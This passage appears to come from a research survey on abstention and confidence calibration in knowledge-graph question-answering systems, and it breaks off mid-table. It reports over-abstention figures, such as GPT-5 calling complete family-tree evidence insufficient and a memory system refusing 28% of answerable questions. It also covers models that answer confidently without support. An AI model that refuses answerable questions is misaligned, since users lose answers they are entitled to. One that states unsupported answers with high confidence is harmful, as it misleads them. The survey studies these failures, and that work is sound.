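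The choice of threshold also reflects an assumption about how common gaps are. Four of the five versions support an answer, so the threshold suits a setting in which 20% of graphs are severed and 20% contain similar distractors. Someone running the system on a graph with more gaps, or in a hospital, could raise the threshold and accept more over-abstention. Pham and colleagues give results for only one threshold, so it is unknown how much over-abstention would increase.

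### What the gate may have learned

About 99% of the severed graphs contain the words "Unknown entity" when the system writes them out as text. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have used this cue. The deletion leaves this label behind, but a real gap often would not, so a gate could abstain correctly on these graphs by detecting the label without checking any path.

The training penalty mentioned earlier, which discourages the network from just learning what a complete graph looks like, doesn't solve this problem. It compares the right question with a mismatched one on the same intact graph, which teaches the network to take account of the question, but the cue remains just as useful for telling a severed graph from its intact partner.

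The gate can't have relied completely on the cue, because a rule that abstained whenever it saw "Unknown entity" would get about 99% of severed graphs right, and the gate got only 67.85%. But it could have relied on the cue in part. Pham and colleagues don't report how often the words appear in the other four versions, and they don't repeat the test without them. The 12.44-point gain therefore probably overestimates what the gate would achieve on ordinary gaps, by an unknown amount.

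The evidence that the relevance notes lowered accuracy on severed graphs is stronger. The plain system and QCFSE both saw the cue, so the cue doesn't explain why accuracy fell when the notes were added.

Constructed tests have for years let models score well by using superficial cues. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* recounts how models could do well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by reading only one of the sentences, or by checking how many words the two shared. SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, replaced automatically generated unanswerable questions with ones people wrote to look answerable.

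GRACE is also narrow in scope. All its questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0 and use the query type that looks up entities or values, so none are yes-or-no questions. The comparison of the plain list, the notes and the gate uses only one language model. Every question also offers abstention as an option, whereas a system in normal use has to abstain unprompted.

### When the remembered answer is true

Like the strict score for GrailQAbility, GRACE counts "euro" as wrong on a severed graph, so a model can be marked wrong for giving a true answer. This probably happens often, because 51% of the questions concern timeless facts, many of which a language model is likely to have learned in training.

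On a severed graph, a model that picks the true answer has probably remembered it, while one that picks either of the other entities has made a false statement. The four options could show how often each error occurs, but Pham and colleagues report only the total. QCFSE-SA still got 32% of severed graphs wrong, and anywhere from none to all of those answers could have been true but unsupported.

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that if a graph may be missing true facts, no strict rule based only on its contents can reject every false unsupported answer and keep every true one. The Paris example shows why. The severed graph is consistent with both a world in which France uses the euro and one in which it kept the franc. A rule based only on the graph must treat the answer "euro" the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Requiring abstention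 on every severed graph rejects the false answers but also loses some true ones.

### Other graph tests that reward abstention

Deleting one triple often leaves a question answerable. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models short lists of triples chosen to answer WebQSP questions, then deleting one triple from each of 1,531 lists. Of the damaged lists, 41.5% had lost every answer that the expected chain of relations would give, 52.4% still supported some of those answers, and 6.1% still supported all of them. Labeling every damaged list as a reason to abstain would therefore have been wrong more than half the time.

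They tested seven open models, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them that they could reply that the facts were insufficient. On the 636 lists that no longer supported an answer, the models responded as follows:

| Response | Range across the seven models |
| --- | --- |
| Abstained | 56.8–74.5% |
| Answered wrongly | 11.6–34.0% |
| Answered correctly, with every correct answer named somewhere in the list | 6.0–15.3% |
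| Answered correctly, with a correct answer that the list didn't name | 0.0–4.7% |

GRACE lacks this breakdown. Depending on the model, between 21.5% and 57.5% of the answers given without support were correct. Memory is the only possible source for few of them, but a model could also have used memory to pick the right name from the list, so the last row is a minimum for the number of answers that relied on memory.

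On the undamaged lists, the same models abstained on 14% to 23% of questions, and giving them the option to abstain lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.7 points. They abstained clearly more often when evidence was missing, so they could detect its absence to some extent. *KG-Guard* found a similar difference without deliberate deletion. Abstention rates were 1% to 11% when the subgraph contained the answer, compared with the 35% to 57% mentioned earlier when it didn't.

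Prompts have a large effect on these rates. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, built graphs from documents that did not contain the answer and counted how often models declined to answer. GPT-4o-mini declined 12.66% of the time with GraphRAG's default prompt and 42.66% of the time with a prompt that told it to answer from the documents and decline if they weren't enough.

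The stricter prompt seems to have lowered scores on answerable questions little, if at all. On a separate set of answerable questions that required combining documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.87% with the stricter prompt and 86.86% with the default. When 40% of the documents were irrelevant, it scored 81% with the stricter prompt and 82% with the default. But the model answered most of the unanswerable questions under both prompts. It is an old and small model, so the difference between the prompts is more informative than the rates at which it answered.

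A strict system can also abstain too often. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory for conversations, stored as a graph in which one link can join several items. The system abstained far more reliably than its competitors on 446 questions that assumed something the conversation didn't support, but it also abstained on 28.0% of 1,540 answerable questions. When the model read the same evidence with a less restrictive prompt, its score on the answerable questions rose by only about eight points, so most of the withheld answers would probably have been wrong.

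### How leading models do

Jwa and colleagues provide the best graph evidence on a leading model. They tested GPT-5 on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about made-up families. The model gets a list of facts, such as who is whose sister, and has to work out how two people are related. Since the families don't exist, it can't answer from memory, much like a model answering questions about a company's private graph.

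GPT-5, with reasoning turned on, had a surprising problem. On a sample of 264 puzzles it often declared complete lists of facts insufficient. Jwa and colleagues then repeated the test with the puzzle's 16 rules for combining family relations in the prompt:

| GPT-5 with reasoning | Without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called complete lists insufficient | 52.7% | 9.8% |
| The same, excluding puzzles open to a step-family or in-law reading | 36.1% | 1.5% |
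| Gave the correct relationship | 44.7% | 89.0% |

With the rules, it also recognised 98.5% of the lists with a deleted fact as insufficient. That combination is far better than any system achieved on GRACE, but these puzzles are much simpler.

Most of the apparent over-abstention came from a disagreement about what the facts imply. For example, CLUTRR has one correct label for the child of an aunt or uncle, but in a real family that child could be a stepchild. GPT-5 declined to answer many puzzles of this kind, which was defensible on a strict reading. It also abstained too often on puzzles without this ambiguity until it was given the rules, even though it got 99.2% of them right when it had to answer. Whether evidence is sufficient depends partly on what the reader may assume, so a test that doesn't state those assumptions can make a careful model look worse than a careless one.

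Smaller models had the opposite problem. Three of the seven open models still gave an answer for 58% to 61% of the lists with a deleted fact, while Qwen3-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B did so for 21% to 25%. The gap was usually obvious, because the deletion left no chain of facts between the two people.

GPT-5 did badly on a test where the missing information was probably harder to notice. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes multiple-choice medical questions that lacked important information and included "insufficient information" as an option. No model abstained on more than 38.2% of them, and GPT-5 had the highest rate of hallucinated answers, 80.8%. These questions involved no graph, and the reasoning settings may have differed from those in the family-tree test. But a clinical case with one detail missing still suggests a likely diagnosis, just as the severed Paris graph still suggests a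 currency. GPT-5's near-perfect score on broken family trees therefore may not carry over to graphs full of related facts.

No published knowledge-graph test of this kind seems to include the strongest models of late 2026. The closest substitute is *AgentAbstain* (2026), which measures whether AI agents carry out tasks they should and refuse tasks they shouldn't. The models averaged 80.6% when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have refused. Missing information was about one and a half times as hard for them to detect as a missing tool.

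Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out right and 65.4% of those it should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better on the tasks it should refuse than on those it should carry out. Newer models may well have improved on both, but these results give no reason to assume that a model better at answering from a graph will also be better at noticing a gap in it.

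## Confidence scores compared with accuracy

Withholding low-confidence answers protects users from gaps in a graph only if confidence falls when evidence is missing. Most research on this problem concerns systems that retrieve text. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) says work on confidence in retrieved graph evidence is less developed, and names BRINK and a system called Ca2KG as the nearest attempts.

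### Nearly certain and mostly wrong

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, introduced Ca2KG and compared it with a plain graph RAG system. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 on WebQSP and on MetaQA, a set of more than 400,000 computer-generated questions about films. These are the plain system's results:

| Questions | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: ECE | Llama-3: accuracy | Llama-3: ECE |
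| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaQA, one hop | 0.554 | 0.433 | 0.724 | 0.264 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 0.177 | 0.821 | 0.470 | 0.242 |
| WebQSP, one hop | 0.340 | 0.646 | 0.579 | 0.330 |
| WebQSP, three hops | 0.031 | 0.908 | 0.004 | 0.739 |

On three-hop MetaQA questions, GPT-3.5 got 82.3% of answers wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.821. The two figures nearly match, as they would if the system gave every answer a confidence close to 1. In that case, a confidence threshold would not help filter out wrong answers.

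However, Ren and colleagues didn't make any question unanswerable, so the table can't show whether confidence drops when a needed triple is missing. The baseline prompt they print also includes the instruction "If the contexts are incomplete or weak, still provide your best possible answer," so a model that guesses is following the prompt. The same prompt asks for a single line containing only the answer, and Ren and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a confidence score from that output.

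The lowest accuracies probably have some cause other than missing evidence. With different prompts, GPT-3.5 answered between 16% and 82% of the three-hop WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 3% for the plain system. If those prompts came with the same retrieved facts, missing evidence can't explain most of the plain system's failures.

Other measurements with GPT-3.5 are much less extreme. In *Double-Calibration*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 to state a confidence for each answer while using two established graph retrievers. On WebQSP, its ECE was 0.196 with RoG and 0.111 with SubgraphRAG, compared with 0.277 without a graph. They also list two hops as the maximum for WebQSP, so "three hops" in Ren and colleagues' results may refer to how far the system searched rather than how many hops the questions needed.

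On the harder CWQ questions, the ECE was 0.274 with RoG, 0.399 with SubgraphRAG and 0.388 with no graph. The evidence from SubgraphRAG raised F1 from 29.5 to 52.2 but did not improve calibration.

Text retrieval has a similar problem. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question and asked them to rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. The ECE, averaged over four question sets, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and retriever.

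They then gave two of the models the passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Average confidence rose when they added the unhelpful passages, even when these had nothing to do with the question. A retrieved subgraph full of neighbouring facts might have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested this. The passage containing the answer was present throughout, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

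By training the models on about 2,000 examples, Liu and colleagues lowered the average ECE from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34, which is still poor. One training rule is that a model should answer from its own knowledge when no passage helps, so models learn to give these answers a suitable confidence instead of abstaining.

### Asking again as if the answer were wrong

Ca2KG tries to expose weak answers by questioning the model about them. It makes four requests:

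1. The model answers the question from the retrieved paths.
2. It answers again, on the assumption that its previous answer was wrong because the evidence was poor.
3. It answers again, on the assumption that its previous answer was wrong because it misused the evidence.
4. It merges answers that mean the same thing and assigns each remaining candidate a probability under each of the three earlier prompts.

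The system then combines the probabilities into a score. If *c*ⱼ(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* under prompt *j*, the score is:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{c_0(a)+c_1(a)+c_2(a)}{3}\times\Bigl(1-\bigl[\max_j c_j(a)-\min_j c_j(a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The first factor is the average probability. The second is meant to penalise answers whose probability varies a lot across prompts. The answer with the highest score is chosen, and its score presumably also serves as its confidence.

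In the published version, the penalty should never apply. The prompt for the last step tells the model to count how many of the three answers match a candidate, divide by three, and use that number under all three prompts. The maximum and minimum are then equal. If *n* of the three answers agree, the formula reduces to:

$$\text{score}=\frac{n}{3}\times(1-0)=\frac{n}{3}$$

Ren and colleagues describe the method as causal inference in which each prompt is a treatment. With this scoring prompt, the method is a vote among three answers, so the only possible scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

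One of their two worked examples fits this exactly. The question is who wrote the films that share a director with *Tiresia*. The model first answered "Luca Fazzi", but both times it had to reconsider, it gave the correct answer, "Bertrand Bonello". Bonello gets 0.67 under every prompt and a final score of 0.67.

In the other example, the model's scores don't follow the instructions. When asked for the capital of Argentina, the model answered "Argentina" once and "Buenos Aires" twice, so Buenos Aires should also score 0.67. Instead, the model gave it 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80. The average is 0.70 and the spread is 0.18, so the final score is 0.70 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.57. The stability penalty therefore changes the score only when the model doesn't follow the scoring prompt, unless the experiments used a different prompt from the printed one.

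In both examples, the first answer was wrong and reconsidering fixed it. Reconsidering could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which would win the vote if the model gave it twice. Agreement can also be misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. None of the prompts includes an option to answer that the evidence is insufficient. If someone deleted the triple for France's currency, the model could still answer "euro" three times from memory and get a score of 1.

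The reported gains are still large. On three-hop MetaQA questions, Ca2KG reduced ECE from the plain system's 0.821 to 0.055 and raised accuracy from 0.177 to 0.896. The table compares several methods on three-hop questions with GPT-3.5. RC-RAG, an earlier method, also asks the model to imagine failures and then discards inconsistent answers.

| Method | MetaQA: accuracy | MetaQA: ECE | WebQSP: accuracy | WebQSP: ECE |
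| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain system | 0.177 | 0.821 | 0.031 | 0.908 |
| Four candidate answers with probabilities, in one reply | 0.837 | 0.094 | 0.492 | 0.449 |
| RC-RAG | 0.815 | 0.084 | 0.794 | 0.139 |
| Ca2KG without steps 2 and 3 | 0.817 | 0.172 | 0.791 | 0.213 |
| Ca2KG | 0.896 | 0.055 | 0.819 | 0.108 |

The plain system is a weak baseline. On MetaQA, asking for four candidates with probabilities achieved most of the improvement in a single request, but this method did much worse on WebQSP. Ca2KG's lead over RC-RAG is small but appears in all four settings tested with GPT-3.5.

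The fourth row is the ablation, in which Ren and colleagues removed both requests to reconsider. The result should be close to the plain system, but its accuracy on MetaQA is 0.817, compared with the plain system's 0.177, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The requests to reconsider account for only about 8 of the 72 points of accuracy gained on MetaQA. Their contribution to calibration is clearer, because adding them cut the ECE from 0.172 to 0.055 on MetaQA and from 0.213 to 0.108 on WebQSP.

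### Scoring the path as well as the answer

An operator can't tell from a low confidence score whether the evidence was weak or the model reasoned badly from it. Lu and colleagues' system, DoublyCal, therefore scores the evidence separately. A small language model proposes up to three chains of relations to follow for each question, with a confidence score for each chain. The system follows these chains in the graph and passes the resulting paths and their scores to a larger model, which writes the answer and gives its own confidence.

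To train the small model, Lu and colleagues needed a correct score for each chain. They started with the share of entities at the end of the chain that are right answers, then pulled it towards one half to allow for small numbers:

$$\text{path confidence}=\frac{0.5+\text{correct entities}}{1+\text{all entities reached}}$$

In one example, the task is to name Snoopy's brother. Following "sibling of" leads to Spike and Belle, of whom only Spike is correct, so the confidence is (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.5. Requiring the sibling to be male leaves only Spike, and the confidence rises to (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. Without the added 0.5 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator, that single match would score 1. Leaving out this adjustment raised the final expected calibration error (ECE) on WebQSP from 0.031 to 0.134.

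The most useful test keeps the same paths and removes only their scores. These are the WebQSP results with GPT-3.5 as the larger model, before a further round of reinforcement learning:

| What the system uses | F1 | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths with scores, then GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 0.031 |
| The same paths without scores, then GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 0.212 |
| The end of the path as the answer, with the path's score | 62.5 | 0.212 |

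Showing the scores to GPT-3.5 barely changed the accuracy of its answers but made its confidence far better calibrated. More surprisingly, the last row shows an ECE of 0.212 when the system used the path scores directly as confidence in the answer, so GPT-3.5 can't just have copied a well-calibrated number. Lu and colleagues suggest that it combines information from several paths. On CWQ, the full system still had an ECE of about 0.18, which is lower than the other systems' ECEs but not low enough to rely on.

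Underconfidence can also cause a high ECE. On two-hop MetaQA questions, a version of DoublyCal without path scores had an F1 of 97.7 and an ECE of 0.437. With so few wrong answers, most of the calibration error must come from correct answers with low scores. GPT-3.5 may have divided its confidence among several correct answers to the same question. Adding path scores reduced the ECE to 0.012. Without them, a confidence threshold would mainly make the system abstain too often on such questions.

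The DoublyCal paper gives one example of a real gap in a knowledge graph. The question is where George W. Bush lived as a child. The graph has no relation for childhood homes, but it records that he was born in New Haven and lists places where he lived, including Midland and Washington. GPT-3.5 answered "Midland" with a confidence of 1 when used with SubgraphRAG, and "Connecticut" with a confidence of 0.3 when used with DoublyCal. Both answers count as wrong in WebQSP because the expected answer is New Haven.

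Bush grew up mainly in Texas, in Midland and later Houston, so the confident answer, though marked wrong, is better than the expected one. The retrieved facts alone don't show that he lived in Midland as a child, so a confidence of 1 was still too high. But the ECE counts this answer as a serious mistake, and a model could improve its calibration on WebQSP by learning to assign lower confidence to such true answers.

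A more basic reason to doubt that path scores would reveal a missing fact is that the small model receives only the question as input and assigns a score before the system looks in the graph. For the Paris question, it might propose following "capital of" and then "currency" with a score of 0.8. If someone deleted France's currency from the graph, it would propose the same chain with the same score. The system would detect the gap only when it followed the chain and found no currency, and it might then give the larger model a different path. Lu and colleagues didn't test this by deleting facts, but they acknowledge that their scores may become less informative when a graph is very sparse.

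### The same question with different evidence

To test whether a model's confidence responds to a gap, researchers must ask the same question with and without the missing fact. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) did this with text passages and medical records in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. Their three-hop questions come from MuSiQue, a Wikipedia-based question set in which one paragraph supports each hop. They showed the model none, some or all of the supporting paragraphs. Whenever they showed any text, they added related but unhelpful paragraphs to bring the total to three, so the model couldn't tell from the amount of text how many supporting paragraphs it had.

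For each version, they sampled ten answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then asked the model, before it answered, to reply with A if the information was sufficient or S if it needed to seek more. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to A, out of the total for the two letters:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{S})}$$

Their training method, SuffiCE, adjusts the model so that this number matches the share of correct answers. One test question asks when the people who first imported slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. The answer is 13 December 1642. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

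| Supporting facts shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| The films were shot in New Zealand | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| The Dutch first brought enslaved people to New York | 0 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Both of these | 0 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Both, plus the Dutch sighting of New Zealand in 1642 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

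Before training, the model was almost certain of its answer once it had two of the three facts, but it never answered correctly without the last one. The same thing happened across the questions in which each hop depends on the previous answer. When the model had the first two paragraphs but not the third, its confidence averaged 0.71 before training, although only 6% of its answers were correct. Training lowered its average confidence to 0.16. This is the closest evidence available on how confidence behaves when the last triple of a path is missing, but the test used paragraphs, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a knowledge graph.

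A low ECE can hide this problem, as it did for the model that labeled every picture a cat. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success when they added evidence, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

On MuSiQue, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation was 0.36 before training. Rescaling its confidence to fit the training data halved the average squared error, from 0.197 to 0.099, but raised the correlation only to 0.39. Rescaling can therefore make a model look much better calibrated while leaving it nearly as insensitive to missing evidence as before. SuffiCE lowered the error to 0.078 and raised the correlation to 0.67. Training only on questions with complete evidence raised the correlation to just 0.53 after the same number of training steps.

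SuffiCE helped with abstention, but the benefit was limited. When the model answered only the 30% of MuSiQue questions it was most confident about, SuffiCE raised the share of correct answers from 45.3% to 56.2%. When it answered only the top 10%, the share rose from 55.2% to 68.9%, so nearly a third of those answers were still wrong.

Models also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on MuSiQue and both medical question sets, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Lowering every score would therefore help some models but make others abstain even more than they should.

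The SuffiCE target also gives credit for remembered answers, so a model that always recalls "euro" should learn to stay confident after the triple for France's currency is removed. For systems that must answer only from the evidence they are given, a graph version would need to count unsupported answers as failures, or use private or invented facts that the model can't have memorized.

It would probably also need examples from the graph it will be used on. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical set and tested it on the other. In both directions, the model became better at ranking cases by how likely it was to answer correctly. But after training on the harder set, its confidence was too low on the easier one, and its average squared error rose from 0.124 to 0.167. If an operator moved such a model to a new graph, its ranking might still be useful, but the operator would have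 to set the threshold again.

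## Logged runs in which the same wrong answer keeps returning

Many organisations use a language model through an interface that hides its internal probabilities. They can still estimate confidence by asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a widely used version of this check. A program sorts *N* sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ answers, the simplest form of the score is:

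$$H=-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\log\frac{n_k}{N}$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when five answers have the same meaning and 0.50 when they split four to one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A measure that ignored meaning reached 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and they warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

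A model can keep giving the same wrong answer because its search keeps returning the same empty or wrong result. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, a June 2026 study by Sahib Julka, calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Julka measured it in a graph RAG system that logs what it retrieves.

### Why agreement can fail

The probability that a system gives response *r* to question *q* is an average over all the contexts *c* that retrieval might return:

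$$p(r\mid q)=\sum_{c} p(r\mid q,c)\,p(c\mid q)$$

Let *c\** be the context that retrieval returns most often, and α the probability that it does so. Separating *c\** from the rest gives:

$$p(r\mid q)=\alpha\,p(r\mid q,c^*)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{other}}(r\mid q)$$

The probability of any answer can therefore differ by at most 1 − α from its probability under *c\** alone. If retrieval returns the same context 98% of the time, the difference is at most two percentage points. Sampling more answers then gives a better estimate of what the model writes from that context, but almost no information about whether the context is right.

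For example, suppose a wrong context leads to the same wrong answer 95% of the time, and every other context leads to the right answer.

| How often retrieval returns the wrong context | Chance that all five samples give the wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 77% |

A model's answers can vary between samples even when the context is fixed. If weak evidence made them vary, sampling would still give a useful warning.

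Retrieved text tends to make answers more uniform even when it is useless. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested two older 7-billion-parameter models using a form of semantic entropy based on model probabilities. On one question set, adding an irrelevant passage lowered average entropy from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama 2 and from 5.66 to 3.73 for Mistral, although such passages did not improve accuracy. Llama 2's entropy rose slightly when it kept its original answer, so the overall fall must come from questions on which the passage changed its answer. Some of the new answers may have been refusals.

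### Ramesses II, five times out of five

One of Julka's examples asks which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion is named after. The Osireion is a monument at Abydos in Egypt, and the correct answer is Seti I. The system went wrong as follows:

1. The search started from the Osireion and the Abydos temple.
2. The graph led from there to Ramesses II, Seti's son, who completed the temple and built another one nearby.
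3. The model received this neighbourhood of the graph and answered "Ramesses II".
4. The system repeated the process for each of five samples and gave the same answer every time.

All the answers agreed, and the graph contained a path to Ramesses II that looked like supporting evidence. Text retrieval led to the same mistake. The only warning came from an automatic classifier, which labeled every retrieved passage as contradicting the answer. Some of the text may therefore have pointed to Seti I without affecting the answer.

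Lock-in can also occur when retrieval returns nothing usable and the model answers from memory, as BRINK's tests suggested models do when facts are missing. For the Paris question, the model might answer "euro" five times after an empty search. If the search started from Paris, Texas, the model might answer "US dollar" five times, with a path to justify it. An operator can detect an empty search from the log, but a search that returns the wrong neighbourhood looks successful.

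### Checking the answers, the passages and the graph

Julka scores the answers, the passages and the graph separately, with a higher score meaning more risk.

The answer check converts each of the five answers into a vector, removes the part that restates the question, and measures how much the vectors still differ.

The passage check uses a classifier to decide whether each of the *K* retrieved passages supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. If *n*ₛ passages support it and *n*₍c₎ contradict it, the score is:

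$$\text{passage score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{n_s-n_c}{K}\right)$$

This gives 0 if every passage supports the answer, 1 if every passage contradicts it, and 0.5 if none does either.

The graph check looks for a path from the entities in the question to the entity in the answer. For an answer with one entity, the score is:

$$\text{graph score}=\begin{cases}1-0.4^{\,|L-\hat L|} & \text{if there is a path}\\ 1 & \text{if there is none}\end{cases}$$

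Here *L* is the length of the path and *L̂* is the number of hops the question should need. For a two-hop question, a two-hop path scores 0 and a one-hop path scores 0.6. The system takes a weighted average if the answer names several entities. An answer such as "yes" names none, so it has no graph score.

The graph check ignores which relations the path uses. "French franc" is two hops from Paris through France's former currency, so it would score 0, just like "euro". The passage check can't distinguish an answer with mixed evidence from one that no passage mentions, since both can score 0.5.

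### How many errors were silent

The tests covered 1,180 questions from six sets. PubMedQA has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and RealMedQA has clinical questions. The other four sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and two versions of HotpotQA, draw on Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, built the graphs, wrote the answers and judged whether they were correct.

Julka compared text retrieval with an adaptive graph system, which gives the model both passages and graph paths and can fall back on text search. The graph system was slightly less accurate on all six sets, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

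An error counted as silent if all five answers had the same meaning and their vectors had the minimum spread. The table also shows overlap, the similarity of the retrieved passages from one sample to the next, where 1 means identical.

| Question set | Graph: errors | Silent | Overlap | Text: errors | Silent | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA | 27 | 67% | 0.99 | 25 | 84% | 1.00 |
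| RealMedQA | 12 | 8% | 0.56 | 11 | 9% | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 94 | 46% | 0.68 | 78 | 59% | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 73 | 18% | 0.52 | 58 | 45% | 0.83 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76 | 55% | 0.80 | 61 | 79% | 0.84 |
| MuSiQue | 57 | 42% | 0.68 | 47 | 51% | 0.90 |
| All | 339 | 42% | | 280 | 59% | |

Under a strict definition, silent errors made up about 13% of all answers from the graph system and 16% of those from text retrieval. If answers only have to match in meaning, the share of errors that are silent rises to 52% for the graph system and 67% for text retrieval.

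The graph system had more silent errors on the sets where it kept retrieving similar passages, which fits the argument about a dominant context. Text retrieval fits the argument less well. On RealMedQA it retrieved nearly the same passages every time and still had few silent errors, though it made only 11 errors there in total. PubMedQA is weak evidence either way, since five identical answers are likely when there are only three possible answers.

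The HotpotQA FullWiki results also give partial support. The five searches for a question nearly always started from the same entities, but the overlap between their paths was only 0.58, so retrieval varied much more than in the Osireion example. Among the 74 wrong answers, greater path overlap went with less variation in the answers, but the correlation was modest (−0.30).

Taking more samples helps only a little. With text retrieval on 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of errors were still silent after 20 samples, compared with 79% after five samples on the larger set.

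Disagreement between answers was still a good warning overall. For the graph system, the answer check had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.81 on each question set. But the check can't flag a wrong answer when all the answers are the same.

### Silent errors without retrieval

Models also repeat mistakes when they retrieve nothing, so a repeated wrong answer doesn't prove that retrieval was at fault. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models science and trivia questions without retrieval and sampled 15 answers to each. Semantic entropy detected mistakes that varied across samples with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUC was only 0.36 to 0.54 when every sample repeated the same mistake.

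They also tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that stayed the same, so stronger models might not avoid the problem. These models are old too, so nobody knows how often the leading models of late 2026 would make silent errors in Julka's system.

Using a different model may help detect these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same mistake, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this to improve a detector that reads a model's internal state. When trained and tested on the same question set, the detector had an AUC of 0.75–0.86 on consistent errors, and adding a second model's internal state raised this to 0.81–0.93. The benefit might be smaller with retrieval, because two models that receive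 the same wrong neighbourhood could both answer "Ramesses II".

### When the search finds nothing

Julka also ran a stress test in which the system had to rely on the graph. Julka turned off the fallback to text search and several other features, including reranking and splitting questions into steps. On RealMedQA, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67.0%. Across RealMedQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, 84% of errors were silent.

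All 48 silent errors on RealMedQA followed an empty search. They lowered the answer check's AUC from 0.81 to 0.23, meaning that wrong answers tended to vary less than correct ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. When the search returned something, the AUC was 0.79. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 110 of the 130 silent errors followed an empty search and 20 a search that found a wrong neighbourhood.

The test changed several features at once, so it can't show which change caused the empty searches. The 84% is also weak evidence about ordinary use. But having the system abstain whenever the search comes back empty may be a simple safeguard, since it would have prevented 158 of the 178 silent errors.

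More varied retrieval would not have fixed these errors. In a separate run on 100 of the RealMedQA questions, Julka randomised the final choice of passages, which reduced their overlap from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. All of them followed searches that returned no passages, so there was nothing to randomise.

Julka describes the model as answering from memory after an empty search, but some of these "answers" may have been refusals. The judge's instructions were to mark replies such as "I don't know" as incorrect, so five identical refusals would count as a silent error. Yet refusing is the right response to an empty search, and the prompt allowed it by instructing the model to base every claim on the context and to report insufficient evidence if it found nothing relevant.

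Two results are consistent with some of the repeated wrong answers being refusals. On the 58 four-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, every reply in the stress test was wrong and the average variation was zero, as would happen if the model gave a standard refusal each time. When Julka asked GPT-4o-mini how likely its RealMedQA replies were to be correct, its ratings separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.89. That would be easy if many of the wrong replies were refusals, but the model could also have recognised that it was guessing. Julka does not report how many replies were refusals.

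The prompt can determine whether a model answers from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages. When given three irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how often a system gives confident false answers when its graph search fails. Refusals could also have inflated the 42% and 59% from the main test, though most of the examples in the paper are definite wrong answers.

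### What the passage and graph checks caught

The adaptive system made 141 silent errors. The logs record the search route for 89 of them, and all 89 searches returned something. The routes for the other 52 are missing, so at least 63% of the silent errors followed a search that found something. In those cases, the graph may have led the search to the wrong neighbourhood, as with the Osireion, or the model may have misread good evidence.

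The passage check, the graph check or both flagged 134 of the 141 silent errors (95%), but they also flagged most other answers. Of the roughly 560 answers in the half that varied least, only 86 passed both checks. The checks therefore flagged about 85% of this half, including most of the correct answers, so a flag does little to help an operator tell a silent error from a correct answer.

Each check was also weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUCs for the adaptive system:

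| Question set | Passage check | Graph check |
| --- | --- | --- |
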